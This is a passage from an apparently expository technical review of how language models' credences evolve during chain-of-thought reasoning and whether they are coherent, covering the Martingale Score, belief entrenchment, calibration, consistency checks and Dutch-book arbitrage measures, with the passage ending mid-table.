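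A language model with frozen weights can still revise its credences during a chain of thought, because each stretch of reasoning gives it more computation. Researchers can test whether these revisions are predictable and, where the answers are known, whether they bring the credences closer to the truth.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. A separate judge model read each chain of thought and assigned a probability to the claim after every step. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

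change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the expected change is zero at every earlier credence, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He et al. call belief entrenchment.

Each model reasoned with no special instructions, with instructions to question its own view, and with instructions to argue only for the view it already held. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and kind of question.

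| Questions | Average slope per step | Growth of a deviation over ten steps, if the slope is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | × 1.44 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | × 2.28 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.103 | × 2.67 |

The last column shows why a slope of 0.037 matters. The fitted line predicts no change at some credence c. A credence d points away from c should be 1.037 × d points away after one step and 1.037¹⁰ × d, or about 1.44 × d, after ten. If c is 50%, a forecast of 60% drifts to about 64% and one of 40% to about 36%. The slope can't stay constant in every chain, though, because with the slope for disputed opinions, any credence above 69% would pass 100% within ten steps.

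On forecasting questions, the slope averaged 0.031 without special instructions. It fell to 0.018 when the models were told to question their views and doubled to 0.062 when they were told to defend them. The result for paper acceptance is harder to explain, because all three negative slopes occurred there when the models were told to argue only for their existing view, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment.

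He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes from debates were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. On the other two kinds of question, 35 of the 36 slopes from debates were positive.

### What a positive slope can mean

A positive slope can come from overly cautious first answers as well as from entrenchment. Suppose a model initially gives 40% to a group of claims of which 30% are true, and 60% to another group of which 70% are true. It then reasons perfectly and correctly assigns 0% or 100% to every claim. Its average credence falls from 40% to 30% in the first group and rises from 60% to 70% in the second, so both averages end twice as far from 50% as they began. If this happened evenly over ten steps, the slope would be about 0.07 per step. That is nearly twice the average that He and colleagues found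 for forecasting, even though only the first credences were at fault.

Outcomes can help separate the two explanations. On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found that combinations of model and instruction with larger scores tended to have worse Brier scores. Forecasts were slightly better than answering 50% every time when the score was near zero, and slightly worse when it was 0.04. This favors entrenchment, because correcting overcautious forecasts should have made them more accurate. But this is a correlation across settings, and some models may have both faults. The same check can't be done for disputed opinions, where the slope was steepest, because they have no recorded outcomes.

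Measurement error pushes the slope in the other direction. If the first reading happens to be too high, the next one will probably be lower, and the credence will seem to fall back. Suppose the true credences have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that satisfies the martingale property exactly will then have a measured slope of

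−5² / (20² + 5²) ≈ −0.06.

With the same errors, a true slope of 0.10 would appear as 0.035. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the positive slopes, and the true slopes may be larger than the measured ones.

The slope can also be zero when credences change predictably. If every credence rose by 5 points per step, whatever its starting value, the fitted line would be flat and the Martingale Score would be zero. The drift would appear only in the intercept β₀.

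A more serious problem is that the slopes may not describe the credence of the model that wrote the text. The judge, usually GPT-4o, was told to give its own probability for the claim, as an independent observer, after reading each step, so the slopes describe how a reader's opinion changes. A reader who is slow to accept a one-sided argument would produce a positive slope even if the writer had been sure from the start. He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of two people and three other models and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, which shows that readers broadly agree with one another. To learn the writer's credence, a tester would have to interrupt the model and ask for it.

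### The answer now and the answer at the end

As a model thinks, its credence in a fixed claim should not move in a predictable direction, but we can usually expect its current answer to improve, which is the reason for letting it think. For example, a model that has to multiply two six-digit numbers immediately will probably be wrong, but after a page of careful working it will probably be right.

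*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities. The commitment is the model's chance of being right if it has to answer immediately, and the verdict is its chance of being right if it continues reasoning to the end.

An exact verdict cannot drift. Suppose that half of all the ways in which a chain might continue end in a correct answer. The next paragraph might lead to a point from which 70% of continuations succeed, or to one from which 30% do. But the next paragraph only sorts the same continuations into groups, so the average over the groups must still be 50%. Zhou and colleagues write Y for the final outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) and Fₜ for the text up to step t, which gives

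E[ E[Y | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ ] = E[Y | Fₜ].

The commitment has no such constraint. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the two probabilities coincide. Any earlier gap between them has to close through predictable changes in the commitment:

commitment − verdict = −(expected drift in the commitment from now to the end).

Two chains of thought can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly even though the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second. A program that accurately predicts final correctness would output 50% for both, so a user could not rely on it to decide which chain to stop. A steady forecast of success is therefore not evidence that further thinking is harmless.

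### How often thinking loses a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's outputs. Every 512 tokens, they copied the unfinished chain, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer, while the original continued. They found 379 points at which the model held a correct answer for the first time within 2,048 tokens, and ran four fresh continuations from each.

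Continuing the chain reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, 48% of new continuations reached the correct answer, compared with 98% at the other points.

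Every chain in this test had already reached the right answer, so further thinking could only preserve or lower accuracy. The 3.6 points therefore do not measure the net effect of longer thinking. Some of the right answers may also have been lucky guesses that the reasoning did not yet support.

A second experiment sharply separated the two probabilities, commitment and verdict. At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a remark into the model's reasoning that claimed there was an earlier error and presented a wrong answer as correct. When they forced an answer immediately afterward, it was correct only 32% of the time and matched the false hint 64% of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the hint. Measuring a credence by interrupting a chain of thought is therefore likely to produce occasional readings that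 reflect the last sentence more than the state of the reasoning.

### Worse answers or different chains

Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length often slope downward at long lengths, and this can happen even when models don't abandon correct answers. The graphs usually include only chains that are still running, and chains on easy problems tend to finish early. Suppose four chains are running and three hold correct answers, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains then finish and no answers change, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%.

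Zhou and colleagues split the total change into the part due to changed answers and the part due to chains finishing. The table gives the results in percentage points for six models trained to reason, on MATH-500 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in accuracy among running chains | Due to changed answers | Due to chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
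| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, answers improved on average in the chains that kept going. They also improved for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder Olympiad problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the improvement was about the same size but no longer statistically clear.

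Stopping early can improve accuracy only slightly. Stopping each chain at its best point, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the smallest model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

### Does longer reasoning inflate confidence?

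A model's confidence in its current answer should normally grow as it thinks, even if it reasons perfectly. Before calculating a distant digit of √n, a sensible model gives each possible digit a credence of 10%, so it has 10% confidence in whichever one it names. After the calculation, it is nearly 100% confident in its answer. Its credence that the digit is a 7 still satisfies the martingale property, because it rises to nearly 100% about a tenth of the time and falls to nearly 0% otherwise, which averages to the original 10%. Only its confidence in the favored answer rises predictably. Rising confidence is therefore a fault only if it rises faster than accuracy.

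Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can make a language model more confident without making it more accurate. In their theoretical model, a language model samples a first hypothesis, and each later token tends to support it. Confidence depends on how consistent the text is, so it grows with length. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on the first hypothesis. This conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the only evidence for it is the paper's experiment.

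In one study, Llama 3.1 8B answered 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. The prompts asked for four different amounts of reasoning before the model stated its confidence. The average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Implied average confidence | Reported ECE |
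|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% | 0.015 |

Accuracy rose by 28 points between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, while average confidence rose by 3. The model was extremely overconfident without reasoning, and heavy reasoning halved the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. This is close to the opposite of the claim that reasoning causes overconfidence. The rise in accuracy also conflicts with the assumption that the first hypothesis determines the answer, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through.

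Their case for a harmful middle range of reasoning depends on the ECE, which was highest for light reasoning. But the reported ECE values and overall gaps cannot both be right, because the ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap. Overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when the overall gap is calculated, but not when the ECE is. A gap of 24.5 points requires an ECE of at least 0.245, but the reported value is 0.015.

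One comparison does fit the claim, because accuracy fell by 8 points from light to medium reasoning while average confidence rose slightly. But with so few questions, this could easily be chance. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and the model may have been less sure in the rest. Hiremath and Hiremath tested a larger Llama model only without reasoning.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examines token probabilities in models that answer questions about images. Once a chain of thought has effectively concluded that an object is 3 inches long, the token "3" is very likely to come next, whether or not the conclusion is correct, so token probabilities then mostly measure whether the answer agrees with the preceding text. Across several models, reasoning made these probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, often while making the answers more accurate.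 The effect was stronger in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was specially trained to reason, than in the ordinary version prompted to reason.

Longer chains went with lower confidence on average, so length did not cause the apparent growth in confidence. This also counts against Hiremath and Hiremath's account. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained a reliable signal and often improved with reasoning. Some of the apparent growth in confidence therefore comes from how it is elicited, and testers can avoid this effect by sampling whole chains instead of reading the last token.

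Measured calibration can worsen over a reasoning chain because the sample changes. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) scored confidence from the token probabilities of each reasoning step in grade-school mathematics problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Average confidence barely changed between steps, so most of the increase must come from lower accuracy. Only longer chains have an eighth step. If longer chains belong to harder problems, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, calibration would seem to worsen even if no chain's confidence had changed.

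### Following confidence through a chain

Zhao also tracked how much the possible answers varied. After each step, Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem five times from that point, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five answers, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they all differ. A chain counted as steady if the entropy never rose noticeably from one step to the next.

On a standard grade-school test of 1,319 problems, steady chains were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%. The difference was larger on MATH-500, at 63.7% against 30.4%. In a smaller sample of 300 grade-school problems, the total fall in entropy was almost unrelated to correctness, partly because some chains converged quickly on a wrong answer.

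A temporary rise in uncertainty can be rational, because a reasoner who discovers a mistake should become less sure for a while. One who never becomes less sure may not be checking. Steady chains may do better mainly because their problems are easier, since a chain whose five answers agree from start to finish also counts as steady. But Zhao found that steady chains still did better after adjusting for rough measures of difficulty. An unsteady chain is a useful warning sign for a user, but steadiness doesn't test whether the model's revisions are predictable.

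Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested whether a chain of thought changes a model's answer at all. They compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions covering common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. Two full reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, changed their answers in 24% of cases, about the same as ordinary chat models at 25%. Smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 changed theirs in 65% of cases and often corrected a mistake.

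Lewis-Lim and colleagues also plotted the probability of the final answer after each step. For the distilled models it typically rose, often sharply at the last step. For Qwen3-32B it was often flat, which suggests that the model had mostly settled on an answer before it wrote anything.

These rising paths do not violate the martingale property, because the researchers chose which answer to follow after the chain had ended. If a perfect reasoner calculates a digit and finds a 3, its probability for "3" will have risen from 10% to 100%. Testing the property requires choosing a claim in advance and including the chains in which the claim's probability fell.

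### Answering the same question again

The martingale property also applies when a model answers one question repeatedly and can see its earlier answers. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B in this setting and found a drift over roughly the first five answers. This drift is a clearer fault than a positive Martingale Score, because the researchers fixed the options in advance and read the probability of each one directly, without a judge. The models also received no evidence and had no room to calculate, since they wrote one answer per line with no reasoning in between.

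Kim and colleagues suggest that the drift ends because the model's earlier answers come to summarize its own uncertainty, and once there are enough of them, another answer changes little.

The repeated format also made Llama less accurate on commonsense questions. Probabilities averaged over its repeated answers picked the right option only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered once. Starting the list with five independently sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78% and reduced the drift. But calibration on these questions got worse even as the credences became more stable, with the ECE rising from 0.13 to 0.20. The ECE fell on two other question sets.

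### Mathematics, forecasts and opinions

All the evidence for entrenchment comes from studies of forecasts, opinions and paper reviews. In mathematics, studies mainly find that further thinking improves the current answer and only occasionally replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The results are compatible because the studies tracked different quantities.

| Study | Questions | Quantity followed | Models trained to reason |
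|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Forecasts, disputed opinions, paper acceptance | A judge's credence in a claim | DeepSeek R1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Correctness of the answer if stopped | Six, with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Zhao | Grade-school and competition mathematics | Spread of sampled answers | None |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Common sense, law tests, science | Probability of the final answer | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and three distilled models |
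| Welch and colleagues | Images, including mathematical diagrams | Token probability of the answer | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense | Probability of each option | None |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | Stated confidence | None |

DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the study by He and colleagues with special training in long reasoning, and it was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others. Such training may help, but one model is weak evidence. All the models in the study are also far less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026.

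None of the studies tracked a model's own credence in a fixed mathematical claim, which is what the theorem about logical inductors concerns. A tester could do this with several hundred random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, where about half are satisfiable. As the model thinks about each formula, the tester would copy its chain of thought at fixed intervals and prompt the model from each copy for the probability that the formula is satisfiable. If a chain finishes early, its last credence should be carried into the later averages so that they cover the same formulas.

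At each point, the tester should ask two separate copies of the model for their credence, using one answer as the earlier credence in the regression and the other to calculate the change. That way, a random error in one answer doesn't make the credence seem to fall back. Knowing which formulas are satisfiable would also let the tester interpret a positive slope. Suppose that 70% of the formulas to which the model first gave 60% are satisfiable. If its average credence in them rises to 70% as it thinks, it has corrected an overcautious start, but if the average goes on to 80%, it has become overconfident.

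## Whether a model's forecasts agree with one another

A tester can also compare a model's credences in different claims at the same moment, often without knowing which claims are true. Suppose a model gives 30% to the claim that a certain number is divisible by 6 and, in a separate conversation, 20% to the claim that the number is even. Every multiple of 6 is even, so no single probability distribution can assign both credences, whatever the number is.

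A consistency check pairs a logical relation between questions with the constraint it puts on their probabilities. In the example, the first claim implies the second, so the first cannot be more probable than the second. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such checks for models that forecast events. The table lists the six main ones.

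| Check | Questions | Constraint | Credences that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A, and "not A" | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% and 60% |
| Paraphrase | A, and B, which means the same | P(A) = P(B) | 40% and 70% |
| Consequence | A, and B, which follows from A | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 30% for A, 20% for B |
| Conjunction | A, B, and "A and B" | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 80% for A, 70% for B, 40% for both |
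| Conditional probability | A, "B, given A", and "A and B" | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for all three |
| Expected evidence | A, B, "A, given B", and "A, given not B" | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 60% for A, but 50% given B and 40% given not B |

The expected-evidence check applies the martingale property to credences that the model outputs all at once, so the tester doesn't have to wait for the model to update them.

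### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

A model's answers vary a little from run to run, so its credences in a claim and its negation will rarely add up to exactly 100%. A useful test therefore has to measure how large an inconsistency is. Paleka and colleagues measure it by arbitrage profit, the amount a bettor could be sure of making by trading on the inconsistency. If the bettor could trade any amount at fixed prices, any inconsistency would yield unlimited profit, so they assume a market maker whose price moves as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p gains log p − log p₀ dollars if the claim is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) dollars if it is false, where log is the natural logarithm.

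Let a be the model's credence in a claim and b its credence in the negation. The bettor moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that the two add up to 1. The combined gain is

log(p / a) + log(p / (1 − b)) if the claim is true, and

log((1 − p) / (1 − a)) + log((1 − p) / b) if it is false.

Raising p increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the bettor can guarantee the most by making them equal. This requires

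p² / (1 − p)² = a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b).

Solving for p and putting the result back into either gain leaves

guaranteed profit = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

For credences of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548, which add up to about 0.995. The bettor moves the prices to roughly 0.45 and 0.55 and gains about 0.010, or one cent, whether the claim is true or false. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for all ten checks, so a model fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least that much.

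The same error of 10 percentage points gives a larger profit near 0% or 100%. For example, credences of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, and the formula gives a profit of 0.057. Treating errors near the extremes as larger is sensible for many purposes, because raising a credence from 1% to 11% changes the odds far more than raising it from 50% to 60%.

### The 2024 results

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. GPT-4o wrote the logically related questions, and a second step rejected sets that lacked the intended relation. The forecasters then answered each question separately. The table shows how often one of them, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini, failed each check. It also shows how strongly arbitrage profit correlated with the Brier score across all the forecasters. A positive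 correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failed, site questions | o1-mini failed, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
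| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The failures were well over the threshold. On negation pairs from the forecasting sites, the average profit against o1-mini was 0.07, which is what a bettor could make from a model that gave 63% to both a claim and its negation. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

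The correlations between consistency and accuracy matter more, because a tester might be able to use consistency to judge a forecaster before anyone knows the outcomes. But only the conditional and conjunction checks had correlations above 0.5 on both sets of questions. On news questions, the forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. They also point out that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other.

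The conditional check may succeed partly because it is hard to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the other five checks in the table. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.07.

### The largest profit across many events

A model's forecasts can pass many small coherence checks and still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of three claims A, B and C, and 90% to each of the statements "exactly one of A and B is true", "exactly one of B and C is true" and "exactly one of A and C is true". The forecasts about any one pair of claims are coherent on their own. But at most two of the three statements can be true together, so a bettor who sells the model a $1 ticket on each for 90 cents collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief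 Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models pair by pair, acknowledges this limit.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid the problem by looking for the best set of bets on all the events at once. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for selling, and the stakes may total at most one unit:

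|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The bettor's gain in outcome j is Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee in every outcome. Each gain is a sum of stakes multiplied by known numbers, so finding the largest guaranteed gain is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

A model gave the probabilities below for one stock's return the next day. The returns are in standard deviations, calculated from the previous 60 trading days.

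| Event | Model's probability | Bettor's stake |
|---|---|---|
| The return is at least −1 and below 0 | 0.4000 | Buys 1/3 |
| The return is at least 0 and below 1 | 0.3833 | Buys 1/3 |
| The return is at least −1 and below 1 | 0.8167 | Sells 1/3 |

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.7833 / 3 for the two purchases and receives 0.8167 / 3 for the sale, a difference of about 0.0111. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchases pays 1/3, which covers the 1/3 the bettor owes on the sale. Otherwise nobody owes anything, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 in both cases.

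The profit also measures how far the model's probabilities are from coherence. It equals the smallest d for which changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

These profits are not comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure. Here, credences of 50% and 60% in a claim and its negation give a profit of 0.05, because a bettor can sell half a share of each for 0.55 in total and pay out 0.50. The logarithmic measure gives 0.01 for the same pair.

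Andrews and Sarkar sorted returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They used 100 pairs of a stock and a date from late 2025, and collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models. The great majority came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which they used for most of their variations.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent at 0.199, so on average at least one of its 14 probabilities would have had to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Rounding can't explain even the smallest of these profits, because the models answered to four decimal places. Random variation can't explain much of GPT-OSS-120B's profit either, because the model gave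 the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time.

Richer logical relations among the events made the forecasts less coherent. Adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day, raised a bettor's profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024. Some increase is unavoidable when a bettor has more events to choose from, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with the same number of events but different links among them. In the more closely linked sets, the questions about joint outcomes covered every way in which one of the other events could happen. Profit was higher in these sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

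The wording around the question had a larger effect. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking could raise the profit about tenfold. In these remarks, the person mentioned things like having had coffee that morning, feeling optimistic about the stock, or having a phone battery at 70%. In one of the most damaging, the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

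A small shift toward a mentioned number is enough to make a model's forecasts incoherent. Suppose a model would normally give an event 30% and its complement 70%, and that mentioning 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way toward that number. The first rises to 34% and the second stays at 70%, so they add up to 104%. A bettor can then guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked, ten times the usual profit against GPT-OSS-120B.

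Relevant information didn't always help either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but instructing the model to count the returns itself made them much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also increased the profit. New information should change a model's probabilities, but if the model gets the same headline with every question, the new probabilities should still be coherent with one another.

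### Other tests of the probability axioms

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven older models on claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o generated the claims, and the researchers kept 517, each with a negated, a more specific and a more general version. When they asked GPT-4o directly for probabilities on a sample of 100, its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of pairs. The average across all seven models was 72%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed this.

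GPT-4o also failed to give the more specific claim a lower probability in 34% of pairs, and failed to give the more general claim a higher one in 26%. These two figures overstate its incoherence because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. The axioms allow equal probabilities unless the reasoner thinks one claim might be true and the other false. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% may also give two slightly different claims the same probability.

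In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used items with exactly three possible answers. A hundred were about whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, and another 60 were about the conclusions of medical studies. For each item they asked ten questions, including whether a given answer was correct, whether it was incorrect, and whether one of the other two was correct. They compared Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that outputs probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B. They read Qwen's token probabilities and also asked it to state probabilities.

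| Model and elicitation method | Average miss from 100%, label and its negation | Average sum for the three labels | Pairs with both above 50% | Pairs with both below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 114% | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 29.3 points | 71% | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 12.2 points | 103% | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |

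The Qwen model's token probabilities usually added up to less than 100%, while the probabilities it stated added up to slightly more. When the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, the token method gave an average of 11% to "the label is entailment" and 42% to "the label is not entailment". Because the two methods gave opposite errors for the same model, much of this incoherence may come from how the researchers read its credences. Jev's errors were smaller but still about five times what its random variation would produce.

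Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning turned off. They cite a separate comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly, so their Qwen results don't indicate how the strongest models perform.

Good calibration does not prevent these failures. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it would give 70% to each of two incompatible answers to the same question. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* measured this problem in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which generated 16 answers to each factual question and then stated its confidence in each. The model was nearly certain of almost every answer, so after the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning, the sum of its confidences in the different answers differed from 100% by an average of about 500 percentage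 points.

The same study compared the model's confidence on two-part questions with its confidence on their second parts. For example, the full question might be where a certain book's author was born, and the second part would be where that author, now named, was born. The researchers measured confidence by how often the model's 16 answers agreed. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident about the full question than about the second part. They treat this as a violation of the axioms because answering the full question correctly requires answering the second part.

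That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith wrote a book and knows that Smith was born in Paris, but the real author is Jones, whose birthplace it doesn't know. The model can coherently be about 90% confident in "Paris" when asked where the book's author was born, and 30% confident in its best guess once told that the author was Jones. The lower confidence is reasonable because the second question corrected a mistake. Some of the 31% may be real incoherence, but the test cannot separate it from cases like this.

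### Separate conversations and shared ones

Models are much more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built 30 sets of related questions about future events and looked for Dutch books. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found one in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once reduced its incoherence almost to zero. Jev, however, was no more coherent when Li and colleagues put all ten questions in one request.

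Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. The evidence fits this conclusion well. A model that has just given a claim 60% can get 40% for its negation by subtraction, so the match doesn't show that 60% was a stable credence. In another conversation that begins with the negation, the model might answer 55% and then subtract to get 45% for the original claim. Each conversation would be coherent on its own, but a bettor who took one price from each could still profit.

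The right test depends on how people will use the credences. Someone who wants a list of probabilities for one decision only needs them to agree within a single conversation, but a company whose model answers thousands of customers separately needs the answers to agree across conversations. Comparing the model with a logical inductor also requires agreement across conversations, because an inductor offers every trader the same prices.

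### Relations that a reasoner may not know

In all of these tests, the tester knew how the questions were related, and most of the questions were about events in the world. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out the theory behind the linear program and notes that the relations among such events are known by construction. For example, each range of stock returns is by definition part of a wider one. A model can usually infer the relation from the wording.

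In mathematics, discovering how two claims are related may be the hard part. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if a certain inequality about sums of divisors holds for every whole number above 5,040. A mathematician who gave the two claims different credences after reading his proof would be making a mistake. But someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis 80% and the inequality 60% in 1983 may have had good reasons for both. Those credences were still incoherent by the classical definition, because the claims were equivalent even before anyone had proved it.

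A fairer check would treat the relation itself as an uncertain claim. Let r be the reasoner's credence that A implies B. If A is true and B is false, the implication fails, so coherence limits the probability of that case to 1 − r. Therefore

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≤ P(B) + (1 − r).

When the reasoner is certain of the implication, r is 1 and this becomes the ordinary consequence check. At r = 0.7, the credence in A may exceed the credence in B by up to 30 points. The mathematician of 1983 therefore passes if their credence that the Riemann hypothesis implies the inequality was 80% or less. A tester could apply this check to a language model by asking for each of the three credences in a separate conversation.

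A reasoner that knows every definition may still be unable to work out whether its credences are coherent. If it gives 100% credence to each clause of a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses, its credences are coherent exactly if the formula is satisfiable. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, so a reasoner with limited computation can't be expected to avoid every Dutch book.

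Dragonevskiy proposes limiting the bettor to combinations of at most k related claims. With k = 2, the bettor can use a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two wordings. With k = 3, the bettor can also use two claims and their conjunction. For any fixed k, a computer can go through all the permitted combinations in polynomial time. Researchers can then report a model's incoherence for each k. But the number of claims is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the Riemann hypothesis and Robin's inequality are just two claims, and their equivalence is hard to recognize.

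For mathematical questions, it would be more useful to group the checks by how much work the relation takes to find.

| How the reasoner can find the relation | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| From the wording | "N is prime" and "N is not prime" | A fault in almost any reasoner |
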